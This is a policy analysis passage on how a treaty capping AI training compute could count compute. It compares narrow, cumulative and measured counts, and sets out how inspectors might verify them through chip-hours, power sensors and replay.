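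Defenders of a narrow count can reply that a compute threshold does not have to catch every risky model. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats a threshold as a way to detect potentially risky models. It argues that crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer scrutiny, such as evaluations, and that regulators should combine compute with other measures. The Frontier Model Forum likewise suggests that compute could be one of several triggers for testing a model directly.

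This reply works fairly well for a trigger threshold. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that it does not pose such a risk. Officials can therefore correct mistakes in both directions, although someone must first notice that a model with a low count is unusually capable.

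A cap leaves much less room for correction because it is meant to stop developers from training a dangerous model at all. If a developer reaches a prohibited level of capability through exempt work, the cap has failed, even though later duties might still limit the model's use or require its deletion.

A treaty that counted only the final model's training could still monitor projects below the cap. Under MIRI's draft, the example project would need advance approval even on this narrow count, so reviewers could ask about the teacher and the rollouts before training begins. But to stop the project, they would need authority to refuse a run whose official total was within the cap. Developers would then lose much of the certainty that made the narrow count attractive, and governments might suspect each other of using that authority for commercial or military advantage.

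Some projects would also escape monitoring. Suppose a developer trains a 1-billion-parameter student on 1.6 trillion tokens generated by the 70-billion-parameter teacher. The student's own training takes 9.6×10^21 FLOP, just below the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22. Generating the text takes 2.24×10^23 FLOP, about 23 times as much, but would not count.

Negotiators might instead keep the narrow count and lower the cap to allow for exempt work. They would have to guess how much exempt work a typical project involves. The example project involves about as much uncounted work as counted work, while the small student involves 23 times as much uncounted work as counted work. A cap set for the first ratio would be far too lenient for the second, and one set for the second would prohibit many ordinary projects. Any single reduction would also favour the developers that relied most on exempt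 methods.

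## The view that all compute behind a model should count

Negotiators could directly count the work that a narrow count leaves out instead of guessing how much there is. Supporters of a broad count would include at least some of the compute used for a model's data, its teacher models and its failed versions. They disagree about how far back to go. The mildest proposal still excludes a good deal of compute, while the strictest would count the compute used for every earlier model that contributed.

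### Inclusion by default

In their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended that regulators count every part of training unless a stated exclusion applies. Training methods change quickly, and a fixed list of techniques would need constant revision. For doubtful cases they proposed two questions:

- Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
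- Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the developer counts the computation. The second question covers computation that is useful only to the model in training, such as generating its own rollouts or the games that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, played against itself. Text from a teacher model could be used to train any number of models, so the study treats it like an ordinary dataset and excludes the compute that generated it. The study also excludes abandoned branches and the training of auxiliary models. It acknowledges that recital 111 of the AI Act points toward counting the compute used to generate synthetic data.

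With these exclusions, the example project's total is 7.42×10^23 FLOP, covering pre-training and both parts of reinforcement learning. That is less than the 8.82×10^23 under the Commission's rule, even though the Commission did not adopt inclusion by default. The study also excludes outputs that never feed into a weight update, so a developer could argue for leaving out the rejected rollouts, which would lower the total to 6.86×10^23.

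Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute. They chose 20% because two standard ways of estimating the same run still disagree by about that much after averaging. The authorities could demand a full count of any technique that worried them. In the example project, reinforcement learning takes only 15% of the total, so the developer could leave all of it untracked. This allowance would be generous under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a developer whose tracked work reached the cap could use almost 2.5×10^23 FLOP more, a quarter of the cap, without tracking it.

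### Counting the whole project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier's first principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is that developers should count all the compute they spend on developing a model, including work that the final model did not strictly need. The February 2025 version counts the training of a teacher model for distillation and any abandoned branches. They criticised the Frontier Model Forum for leaving out abandoned branches and recomputation, exclusions they consider loopholes. A later revision limits the principle to compute "upstream" of the final system, which would probably exclude abandoned branches.

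They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as an example of a misleading narrow count. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model. They say the developer distilled some of V3's abilities from R1.

Two of the seven principles are exemptions, one for open resources that a developer gets from others for free and one for work that only reduces risks to society. Developers could use reasonable estimates when they lack exact figures, such as when they query another company's closed model. They would have to file an auditable, itemised report justifying each estimate and exemption, much as companies do in financial accounting. Regulators would update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

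The remaining principle is to set separate thresholds for compute and cost. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can trade one for the other, because generating data by machine takes a lot of compute but little money, while having people write it costs a lot and takes no compute. Erben and colleagues saw little advantage in a cost threshold. The price of compute falls every year, and there is no agreed rule on whether to include salaries or experiments. Under a treaty, governments would also have to agree on how to price chips that a government supplies to its own state laboratory.

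### How much final training runs leave out

Company accounts give a rough idea of how much a whole-project count would add. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

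For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from stock-market listing documents. The figures cover October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax and July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai. They estimated the operations behind each released model and converted them to dollars, using assumed chip efficiency and rental prices. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video models. Without them, the share would be about 12%.

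OpenAI's total of about $5 billion is less certain. Epoch AI, which published both analyses, drew it from press reports of investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch also had to assume that OpenAI's accounts spread research costs over two years.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of operations probably differ. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer operations. If final runs took 10% of spending and research used its chips half as efficiently, final runs would account for about 18% of operations, still a small minority. The totals also cover everything a company was working on, so they do not break research down by model.

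Even so, the choice of what to count can change which of two models appears larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments.

### Tracing a model's causal history

*Compute Thresholds*, a proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, traces computation further back. It would forbid training runs above a "Horizon threshold" by default, and would measure a run's size by adding up all the computation in its causal history. This includes the training of any base model, of any model that may have written some of the data, and, recursively, of the models behind those models. If a developer fine-tunes model X to make Y, and then fine-tunes Y to make Z, the training of both X and Y counts toward Z. The tracing stops at random starting values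 and at data that provably existed before September 2021.

A recursive count would prevent developers from approaching a forbidden capability in small steps. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes how a model could generate high-quality data for training a better model, which could then do the same for its successor. Suppose a developer trains ten generations this way, using 9×10^23 FLOP for each. If only its own training counts, every generation complies with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Under a recursive count, the second generation exceeds the cap, with a total of 1.8×10^24 FLOP.

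Anthony Aguirre proposed a similar rule in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (2025), his essay on limiting advanced AI. Under his rule, a computation counts if changing its result could have changed the model, but the count does not extend back past a point where a person significantly changed the input. Training a distillation teacher therefore counts, while training trial models that people reject on their own judgment does not.

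### The example project under a full count

Adding every entry in the example project's account gives 7.69×10^24 FLOP, nearly eight times the cap. That is more than eleven times the narrow total and almost nine times the Commission's.

| Counting rule | FLOP counted | Share of a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final model's own training | 6.72×10^23 | 67% |
| Joint Research Centre test, all rollouts included | 7.42×10^23 | 74% |
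| European Commission's cumulative count | 8.82×10^23 | 88% |
| Everything after the treaty took effect | 1.39×10^24 | 139% |
| Aguirre's rule, with people rejecting the abandoned branches | 7.39×10^24 | 739% |
| Everything, including the teacher's training | 7.69×10^24 | 769% |

The teacher's training makes up 82% of the full count. Negotiators might exempt it because it predates the treaty, but the project would still exceed the cap by 39%. A second developer with more memory and no failed branches could make the same model for 8.82×10^23 FLOP and comply. If the cap is meant to limit what models can do, it is hard to justify banning one of two identical models because its developer was less efficient or less lucky.

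Supporters of a full count could reply that developers learn from failed branches, so a developer with a large research budget will usually build better models. Companies seem to agree, since Epoch's figures show that they use most of their research compute on something other than final runs. This is a good argument for limiting a developer's total compute, but a weaker one for counting each failure against a particular model.

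### Where the research for one model ends

Developers often use the results of one experiment in several models. Suppose a laboratory uses 3×10^23 FLOP to compare training methods and then trains three models with the best method. It could count the full amount toward each model, split it equally among the three, or call it general research and count none of it. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP per model, the first option would use 30% of each model's allowance and the second 10%.

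Casper and colleagues accept that some such grey areas are inevitable, and give the example of basic research that a developer later uses in a model. They would have the developer explain its choices in the itemised report. Under a treaty, the parties could at least see from the report what they disagree about, but they would still need a rule for dividing shared research. Erben and colleagues avoid the problem by treating abandoned work as a contribution to the field in general, but this ignores most of what Epoch measured.

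Aguirre's cutoff at human judgment has a different weakness. If software compares 100 trial models and keeps the best, all 100 would seem to count, because a change in any of them could have changed the choice. But if an employee makes the same choice from the same scores, the 99 rejected trials do not count. Developers could have a person approve each selection to lower their counted compute, and inspectors would have to decide whether that person had exercised any real judgment.

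### When most models share a few ancestors

A recursive count also becomes less informative when models derive from the same few earlier ones. Suppose two developers train students on text from the example project's teacher, which took 6.3×10^24 FLOP to train. One uses 10^22 FLOP for its student and the other uses 9×10^23. The second student has had 90 times as much training as the first, but its recursive total is only 14% higher, at 7.2×10^24 FLOP compared with 6.31×10^24. Both totals exceed the cap, as would the total for any other student of that teacher, however little compute its own training used.

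The same would apply to further training of existing models. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 is already well above 10^24 FLOP, so a recursive cap at that level would make it illegal to fine-tune the model on even a single sentence. Some advocates of a cap might want to ban all further development of such models, but a treaty could state that ban explicitly instead of imposing it through the compute count. Alternatively, the treaty could count only compute used after it takes effect. This would still prevent developers from passing the cap in small steps from one new model to the next, but it would give a lasting advantage to those that already had powerful teacher models.

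A model's ancestors can also be hard to identify. Denain and Wu report that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Z.ai may have deliberately trained GLM-5 on Claude's outputs, or GLM-5 may have picked up the name from AI-generated text on the web. Read literally, *Compute Thresholds* would count all of Claude's training compute toward GLM-5's total in either case, since it covers any model that "may have been used" to generate some of the data. A workable rule would need to exempt ancestors that contributed less than some minimum amount of text. Casper and colleagues' exemption for free, open resources would solve much of the problem with web text.

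### The exemption for safety work

To avoid discouraging safety work, Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society and do not make the model more capable. Their examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for national security risks.

Developers might exploit the exemption by presenting capability work as safety work, a practice known as "safetywashing". Casper and colleagues recognise this risk and would require a rigorous, auditable justification for each exempt activity. Erben and colleagues advise against any such exemption. They argue that safety and capability techniques are often hard to separate, and that safety techniques can also make a model more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more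 useful.

Testing and data filtering are easier to exempt than training, because they leave the weights unchanged. For safety training, a small reserved allowance would be harder to abuse than an open-ended exemption. An allowance of 1% of the cap would let the example project's developer fine-tune its model on about 240 billion tokens. A developer that spent the whole allowance on mislabelled capability work would gain only that 1%.

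## The view that a treaty should count only what inspectors can measure

Narrow and broad counts both depend on facts that developers know and inspectors mostly do not, such as how many tokens a teacher model generated or whether a training branch was really abandoned. A third view holds that rival governments should count only what inspectors can measure for themselves, even if the total then describes less precisely how a developer made its model.

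### Why the evidence might come first

Existing laws operate without independent measurement of compute. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. A rival government, unlike a domestic regulator, cannot demand documents from a company or fine it for falsifying them.

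Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. A counting rule that nobody can check adds to this problem. Suppose a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP counts the teacher's text and the rollouts. In the example project these take 2.1×10^23 FLOP, or 21% of the cap. A developer loses that much of its allowance if its government enforces the rule, and nothing if its government ignores it. Even if both governments comply, neither can prove it to the other.

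Researchers who study verification usually take the rule as given and look for ways to check it. Proponents of the measurement view would instead choose a rule that fits the available checks.

### What outsiders can observe

AI chips are the easiest part of a project to inspect. Baker and colleagues explain that they are fairly specialised and fill large buildings, whereas datasets and algorithms take up almost no space. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and compare serial numbers with a register. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such visits as highly effective but invasive. It also gives a high rating to a less invasive method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. Both methods show where chips are, which is what export controls require, but reveal little about what the chips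 are doing.

The next measure is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour, which cloud companies already use to bill customers. Ansari considers billing records usable now, although each provider's records cover only its own machines. Electricity meters can confirm that chips were running. Sensors can also record how a chip's power use varies from moment to moment and how much data it exchanges with other chips.

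Inspectors can learn more from declared code and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights from various points in training). Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early plan for using such evidence. As Erben and colleagues describe it, chips log their own activity, regulators regularly inspect the logs, and authorities track chips through the supply chain. Shavit's proposal also included replaying part of a run, a method researchers had described by 2021. The developer hands over its code, data and checkpoints, and inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether they get the same results. This takes much less compute than repeating the whole run, but it requires a computing site that both sides trust with some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About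 AI Development*.

The technology is still immature. Ansari lists chips that securely count their own operations as still needing research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years to deploy them widely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a group of chips, as raw evidence for later checks.

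Even if all of this worked, inspectors would still depend on the developer's records for some facts. They can use a replay to confirm that a model trained on a certain text, but not to find out how many other texts a teacher model generated before the developer chose that one. Teacher models that belong to other companies are even harder to account for. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a training dataset made with 17 different models, many of them closed models with undisclosed compute. Inspectors would also have to rely on experiment logs and interviews to learn whether a developer had really abandoned a branch.

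### Counting everything unless the developer shows otherwise

The simplest rule inspectors could check would count everything run on declared chips as training by default. Inspectors would multiply chip-hours by an agreed number of operations per hour, much as some arms treaties assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. To deduct any of the total, the developer would have to show that the chips were doing something else. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar argument, in which a data centre's operator shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

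Suppose the developer in the example runs 1,000 declared chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and averages 40% of that, or 1.44×10^18 operations per hour. The developer uses the chips for the example project and, the rest of the time, to serve customers.

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours | FLOP at the agreed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | 1,193,000 | 1.72×10^24 |
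| Abandoned branches | 208,000 | 3×10^23 |
| Recomputing activations | 146,000 | 2.1×10^23 |
| All other work on the model | 613,000 | 8.82×10^23 |
| **Total** | **2,160,000** | **3.11×10^24** |

Without any deductions, the project is at three times the cap. If the developer can show which hours went to customers, the total falls to 1.39×10^24, which is still over the cap. The developer must also prove that it abandoned the branches and that some of the arithmetic in its training runs was repetition to reach the 8.82×10^23 that the European Commission's rule would give. Inspectors cannot see that repetition from outside, because it happens within each training step.

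The agreed rate matters as much as the hours. Inspectors can also work in the other direction and ask how many chip-hours the declared work explains. One method that Baker and colleagues set out uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Cautious inspectors would assume high utilisation, so that an unusually efficient developer could not have spare hours unaccounted for. But this can make an honest developer look guilty. If they assumed 60% in the example, the declared 8.82×10^23 FLOP would account for only 408,000 of the 613,000 hours the work took. The other 205,000 hours would seem enough for another 4.4×10^23 FLOP, almost half the cap. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best efficiency achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping the developer reach it. A government might not want to make a rival's chips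 more productive, though Baker and colleagues suggest that payment could make this easier to accept.

### Telling training from inference

Customer use is by far the largest deduction in the example, so the rule depends heavily on whether inspectors can tell inference from training. This is currently possible under test conditions, because the backward pass and weight update in training affect how a chip draws power.

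Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power supply of a single AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and other computing. The classifier was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the clearest sign of training, probably because the chip spends that step moving data to and from memory and draws less power. The recordings of AI training covered three ordinary forms of it, but not reinforcement learning.

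Inspectors could instead learn what permitted work looks like and investigate anything different. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting them read the code briefly while they record a chip's power use. After that, they would need only the power sensor. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on one chip running a small model. The monitor flagged all openly run training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But it needed a complete and honest set of reference recordings. When they omitted idle time, the monitor flagged nearly all idle time.

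These results are encouraging for a new technique, but a data centre contains many chips. At Kimpson's rate of false alarms, 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm, and inspectors could combine readings from many chips, but the accuracy may not carry over to a data centre.

Checking network connections is a more robust test. Large training runs link thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates, while a chatbot can run on a few dozen to a few hundred. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text but not the updates needed for large-scale training. Inspectors could check the cables and equipment without seeing any code, and existing technology would probably be enough.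 But the limits might also prevent some legitimate uses, such as generating video.

It is uncertain how long these differences will last. Scher and Thiergart say that connection limits and classification by outside sensors depend on how AI is currently developed, and they expect replay and code inspection to outlast changes in method. Reinforcement learning already complicates both sensor classification and replay. In the example project, 63% of the reinforcement learning compute goes into generating rollouts, which a sensor would correctly classify as inference. One safeguard for replay requires inspectors to put the training data in a random order, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot do this when the model generates its own data during training.

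As algorithms improve, inspectors will also need to watch for smaller groups of chips. A run at the cap would take 1,000 of the example's chips about a month. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, about 37 chips could do the same in a month after three years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and concluded that as thresholds fell, monitoring declared sites would become more expensive but remain feasible, while finding undeclared sites would not remain feasible. Counting by chip-time therefore works only if nearly all the relevant chips are on the register. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* addresses this by banning groups of more than 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of the example's chips would need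 about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

Some of these methods may not work with a cap this low. Baker and colleagues designed their method for projects that use thousands of chips over several months. Even 2,000 of the example's chips running for two months would perform about 4×10^24 operations, four times the cap.

### The evidence each kind of compute requires

The table applies to cases where inspectors already know where the chips are. Intrusiveness is low if meters, sensors or billing data are enough, medium if inspectors need regular access to the building, and high if they need to see code, weights, data or internal records.

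| Kind of compute | Evidence needed | How intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Chip-hours, power use and network traffic to detect it; replay from checkpoints to confirm the amount | Low to detect, high to confirm |
| Fine-tuning | Power use to detect a weight update; checkpoints to identify the starting model | Low to detect, high to link to a model |
| Rollouts | Chip-hours for the total; logs linking generated text to a later training step | High, because the work itself is inference |
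| Teacher training | The same as pre-training if it happens on declared chips; old records if it happened earlier or elsewhere, plus proof of which data the teacher wrote | High, and impossible if the records no longer exist |
| Discarded branches | Chip-hours and power use to show that training took place; checkpoints, experiment logs and interviews to show that nothing from it survives in the final model | Low to detect, high to exempt |
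| Inference for customers | Power use that matches approved work, or restricted connections between chips; usage logs to show what happened to the outputs | Low to medium for the activity, high for its purpose |

For most kinds of compute, inspectors can confirm that computation took place far more easily than they can determine its purpose. Counting rules that depend on purpose, including several of the Commission's exclusions, are therefore the most intrusive to enforce.

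### Overcounting and the cost of exemptions

The obvious objection to a measured count is that it includes harmless work. Answering customers, testing a model for dangerous behaviour or running a climate simulation would all count toward a developer's limit unless the developer could prove what the chips were doing. Power readings alone may not be enough to prove this, because some scientific computing also draws high power for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training.

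Negotiators could respond by raising the cap. In the example, a cap of 3.11×10^24 would cover everything the developer's chips did in 90 days, and inspectors would not have to classify any of it. But the developer could then stop serving customers and use the entire allowance for training, which is 3.5 times the compute that the Commission's rule counts for the example project. If algorithms improve threefold each year, that difference equals about 14 months of algorithmic progress.

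A smaller increase, to 1.4×10^24, would cover the abandoned branches and the recomputation but not customer use. A developer with no failed experiments and plenty of memory could turn the extra allowance into about 58% more useful training, equivalent to about five months of progress at the same rate. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for not having to inspect every laboratory's experiment logs. Separating training from customer use matters much more, and it is the distinction that sensors can help verify, so if negotiators can verify only one distinction, it should probably be this one.

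The alternative is to keep the cap low and grant exemptions. Each exemption would need its own evidence, and most would require inspectors to see the records that the measured count was supposed to make unnecessary. A long list of exemptions would largely turn the measured count into the Commission's rule, with rival states checking each other's paperwork.

A measured count can also miss compute that matters. It covers only work done on declared chips while the treaty is in force, so it leaves out the 6.3×10^24 FLOP that went into the example's teacher. Inspectors also measure chip-hours for a whole building, so they need the developer's records to divide those hours among the models trained there.

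The most extreme version of this view would replace the cap on training with a limit on how many chips a developer may own. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors would then only need to look for undeclared chips and could ignore how developers used the declared ones. But to keep a developer below 10^24 operations a year, the limit would have to be about 80 of the chips in the example. A limit that low would be easy to check, but it would also prevent most large-scale use of existing models.

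### A broad definition with a measured proxy

A treaty can use one measure for its legal limit and another for routine inspections. It could define training compute broadly, including rollouts and private synthetic data, and require developers to declare their totals. Inspectors would routinely measure something narrower, such as the chip-hours that a developer has not shown to be customer use. If the measured figure exceeded an agreed level or did not match the declaration, the developer would have to open its records.

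Erben and colleagues describe parts of a similar arrangement for the European Union, although they do not recommend a particular verification system. Alongside their inclusive definition, they review fairly coarse checks, such as comparing a developer's estimates with its energy use or with cloud companies' data on how much compute it could have used. They treat a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, but note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Margins of that size may suit a reporting duty, but under a cap even a factor of two should at least prompt questions.

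In the example, the proxy might be 694,000 chip-hours, which equals the cap at the agreed rate. The developer's 967,000 hours of non-customer work would trigger a closer inspection. If the treaty exempted abandoned branches and recomputation, the developer could then give inspectors its logs and code to show that it had complied. A project that used 500,000 hours would normally not have to open its records, which limits the intrusion to the largest projects.

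The treaty would have to state that only the broad definition determines whether a violation has occurred. Otherwise, a developer below the proxy could claim compliance no matter what else emerged, and one above it could be condemned for harmless work. The definition would still have some force where inspectors could not measure compute directly. Baker and colleagues observe that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a false declaration. For unclear cases, they suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving to more intrusive checks and finally to temporary shutdowns of the chips concerned.

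This arrangement depends on governments agreeing in advance to open records when the proxy requires it. A state might refuse because the project is a military secret, and its rivals could not tell whether it was hiding a violation or protecting a legitimate programme. Baker and colleagues suggest treating the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Other states could then respond without first proving how many operations the project had used.

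## Fine-tuned and merged models: carrying earlier compute forward

Developers often start from an existing model and keep the benefit of its earlier training. A cap therefore has to specify whether the new model's total begins at zero, so that only the new training counts, or at the parent model's total, so that everything done to the weights counts, no matter who did it or when. A treaty could also count only additions above some cut-off. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several, nearly all for trigger thresholds.

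### Growing a model past the limit

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes what a developer can do if the compute total restarts with each training run. A developer with a model below the limit wants a better one, but training it from scratch would exceed the limit. The developer therefore continues training the existing model on general data, using an amount of compute that is below the limit on its own.

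In the example project, pre-training the 7-billion-parameter model takes 6.3×10^23 FLOP. A second run on another 15 trillion tokens would take the same amount again. The model's training would then total 1.26×10^24 FLOP, which exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP even though neither run does so alone.

Model expansion works similarly. The developer copies a small model's weights into part of a larger network, adds new weights and trains the result. The expanded network learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch. Suppose the developer doubles the example model to 14 billion parameters and trains it on 10 trillion tokens. This training takes 8.4×10^23 FLOP, and the total is 1.47×10^24 FLOP with the original pre-training included. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of compute rules, still lists both techniques among the ways to build a frontier model below a threshold.

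Counting the parent's compute would close this loophole, but expansion also creates another one because it saves compute. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos reviewed, expansion saved 20–76%. If it halved the compute, a model that would take 1.6×10^24 FLOP from scratch could take 8×10^23, including the small model's training, and would comply with a cap of 10^24 even if every operation counted. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth as a precaution. The limit for expanded models would then be 5×10^23 or 2×10^23.

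The evidence for such a large adjustment is thin. The 76% figure comes from an image model. Savings for language models ranged from about 20% to 60%, mostly on models such as BERT-Base and GPT-2 Medium, which are tiny by current standards. Expansion is also only one of many ways to train more efficiently, and a treaty could not easily set a separate cap for each.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, has a more direct remedy. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so the treaty's technical body could leave expansion off the list. If expansion were allowed, it would be unclear which compute limit applied. Training an enlarged network might count as pre-training, because many of the weights are new, or as post-training, which has a limit ten times lower, because the other weights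 were already trained.

### Where to set a cut-off

Pistillo and Villalobos did not want regulators to count all fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They looked instead for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model's general abilities.

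Their data came from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how loss falls as compute grows. The standard deviation of the loss was about 1%, so they needed a fall of about 2% to be 95% confident that a model had really improved. They took loss to vary with compute to the power of −0.15. The compute needed for a 2% fall, as a multiple of the original amount, is then:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. Under their proposal, fine-tuning counts toward the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

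The result depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of −0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a 2% fall in loss would take about 50% more compute. The method also identifies the smallest improvement that researchers can detect, which may differ from the smallest that matters for safety.

The European Commission uses a cut-off of one third for a different purpose, to help decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with legal duties of its own. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk significantly, but it gives no calculation. It chose a fraction over a fixed amount because training on a given quantity of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed amount would treat models of different sizes unequally. For a model of any size trained on 15 trillion tokens, the one-third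 cut-off is about 5 trillion more tokens.

If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 if it does not. The substitute is usually lower, and therefore stricter, than a third of the original model's actual compute. For the example project's base model, a third of the actual compute is 2.1×10^23 FLOP, more than six times the substitute.

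The one-third test does not change the Commission's cumulative count, which still includes all the compute used to train reused weights. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the test applies only to downstream companies. Anything the original provider does later is part of the same model. The European Commission expects downstream companies to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*.

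These two rules can leave a model above a threshold with nobody clearly responsible for it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and another adds 2×10^24. The total of 1.1×10^25 passes the AI Act's threshold. But the addition is only 22% of the original, so the second company does not become a provider, and the first company did not make the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines identify who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. In Europe this could lead to a missing notification, while under a cap companies could produce a prohibited model without any of them clearly breaking the rules.

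California's vetoed SB 1047 set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That much compute is 30% of the bill's main threshold of 10^26, but only 3% of the compute behind a model trained with 10^27. The rule also applied only when the parent model was already above the main threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as allowing a developer to start from a model of 10^25 operations and fine-tune it without limit, a loophole they were trying to close.

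MIRI's draft also sets a fixed limit of 10^23 FLOP for any post-training run. By the draft's estimate, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many such models, so governments cannot stop people from using them but could still prevent large modifications.

The table compares how much training a developer could add to three models before reaching each cut-off. It scales SB 1047's figures down to a cap of 10^24 and leaves out the bill's cost test.

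| Cut-off | Model of 10^23 FLOP | Example base model, 6.3×10^23 | DeepSeek-R1, about 4×10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% | 1.5×10^22 | 9.5×10^22 | 6×10^23 |
| European Commission, one third | 3.3×10^22 | 2.1×10^23 | 1.3×10^24 |
| SB 1047, scaled | No limit | No limit | 3×10^23 |
| MIRI draft, per run | 10^23 | 10^23 | 10^23 |

The percentages allow more additional training for models that have already had more. A one-third rule would let a developer add 1.3×10^24 FLOP to DeepSeek-R1, which is more than the cap would allow for a whole new model. This may be sensible for deciding who has to file documents, but a limit on capability should do the opposite.

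### Why percentages suit a cap poorly

A percentage cut-off also lets developers pass the cap through repeated additions, none of which count. Suppose a treaty ignored any addition below 15% of a model's latest total. A developer that started from the example base model and added 14% each time would pass the 10^24 FLOP cap with the fourth addition and reach 2.3×10^24 FLOP with the tenth. If the cut-off were one-third and each addition were 33%, the model would pass the cap with the second addition and reach 1.1×10^25 FLOP, eleven times the cap, with the tenth.

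Pistillo and Villalobos avoid this by adding up the instalments. But someone has to keep a running total for each model, across every company that trains it, and an authority with that information could count all the compute. Even with a running total, the exemption raises the cap in practice. A developer could pre-train a model to just under 10^24 FLOP, then fine-tune it with another 14.9%, for a total of about 1.15×10^24 FLOP, and none of the fine-tuning would count.

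Recent post-training methods also weaken the assumption that small additions make little difference. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data. The fine-tuning took about 2% of the original training compute. They caution that small models improved this way seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 is a more general example. If post-training took 20% of its total compute, it used a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which is above the 15% cut-off but below one third.

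Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, including a training method reported to improve performance drastically with 0.1–1% of pre-training compute. Their 15% figure comes from a scaling law for general training, so it cannot be used to predict the effect of training aimed at a particular skill. A treaty therefore cannot assume that additions below a set percentage are harmless. Counting every operation would not solve this problem, because a 2% addition raises the total by only 2%, whatever its effect on the model.

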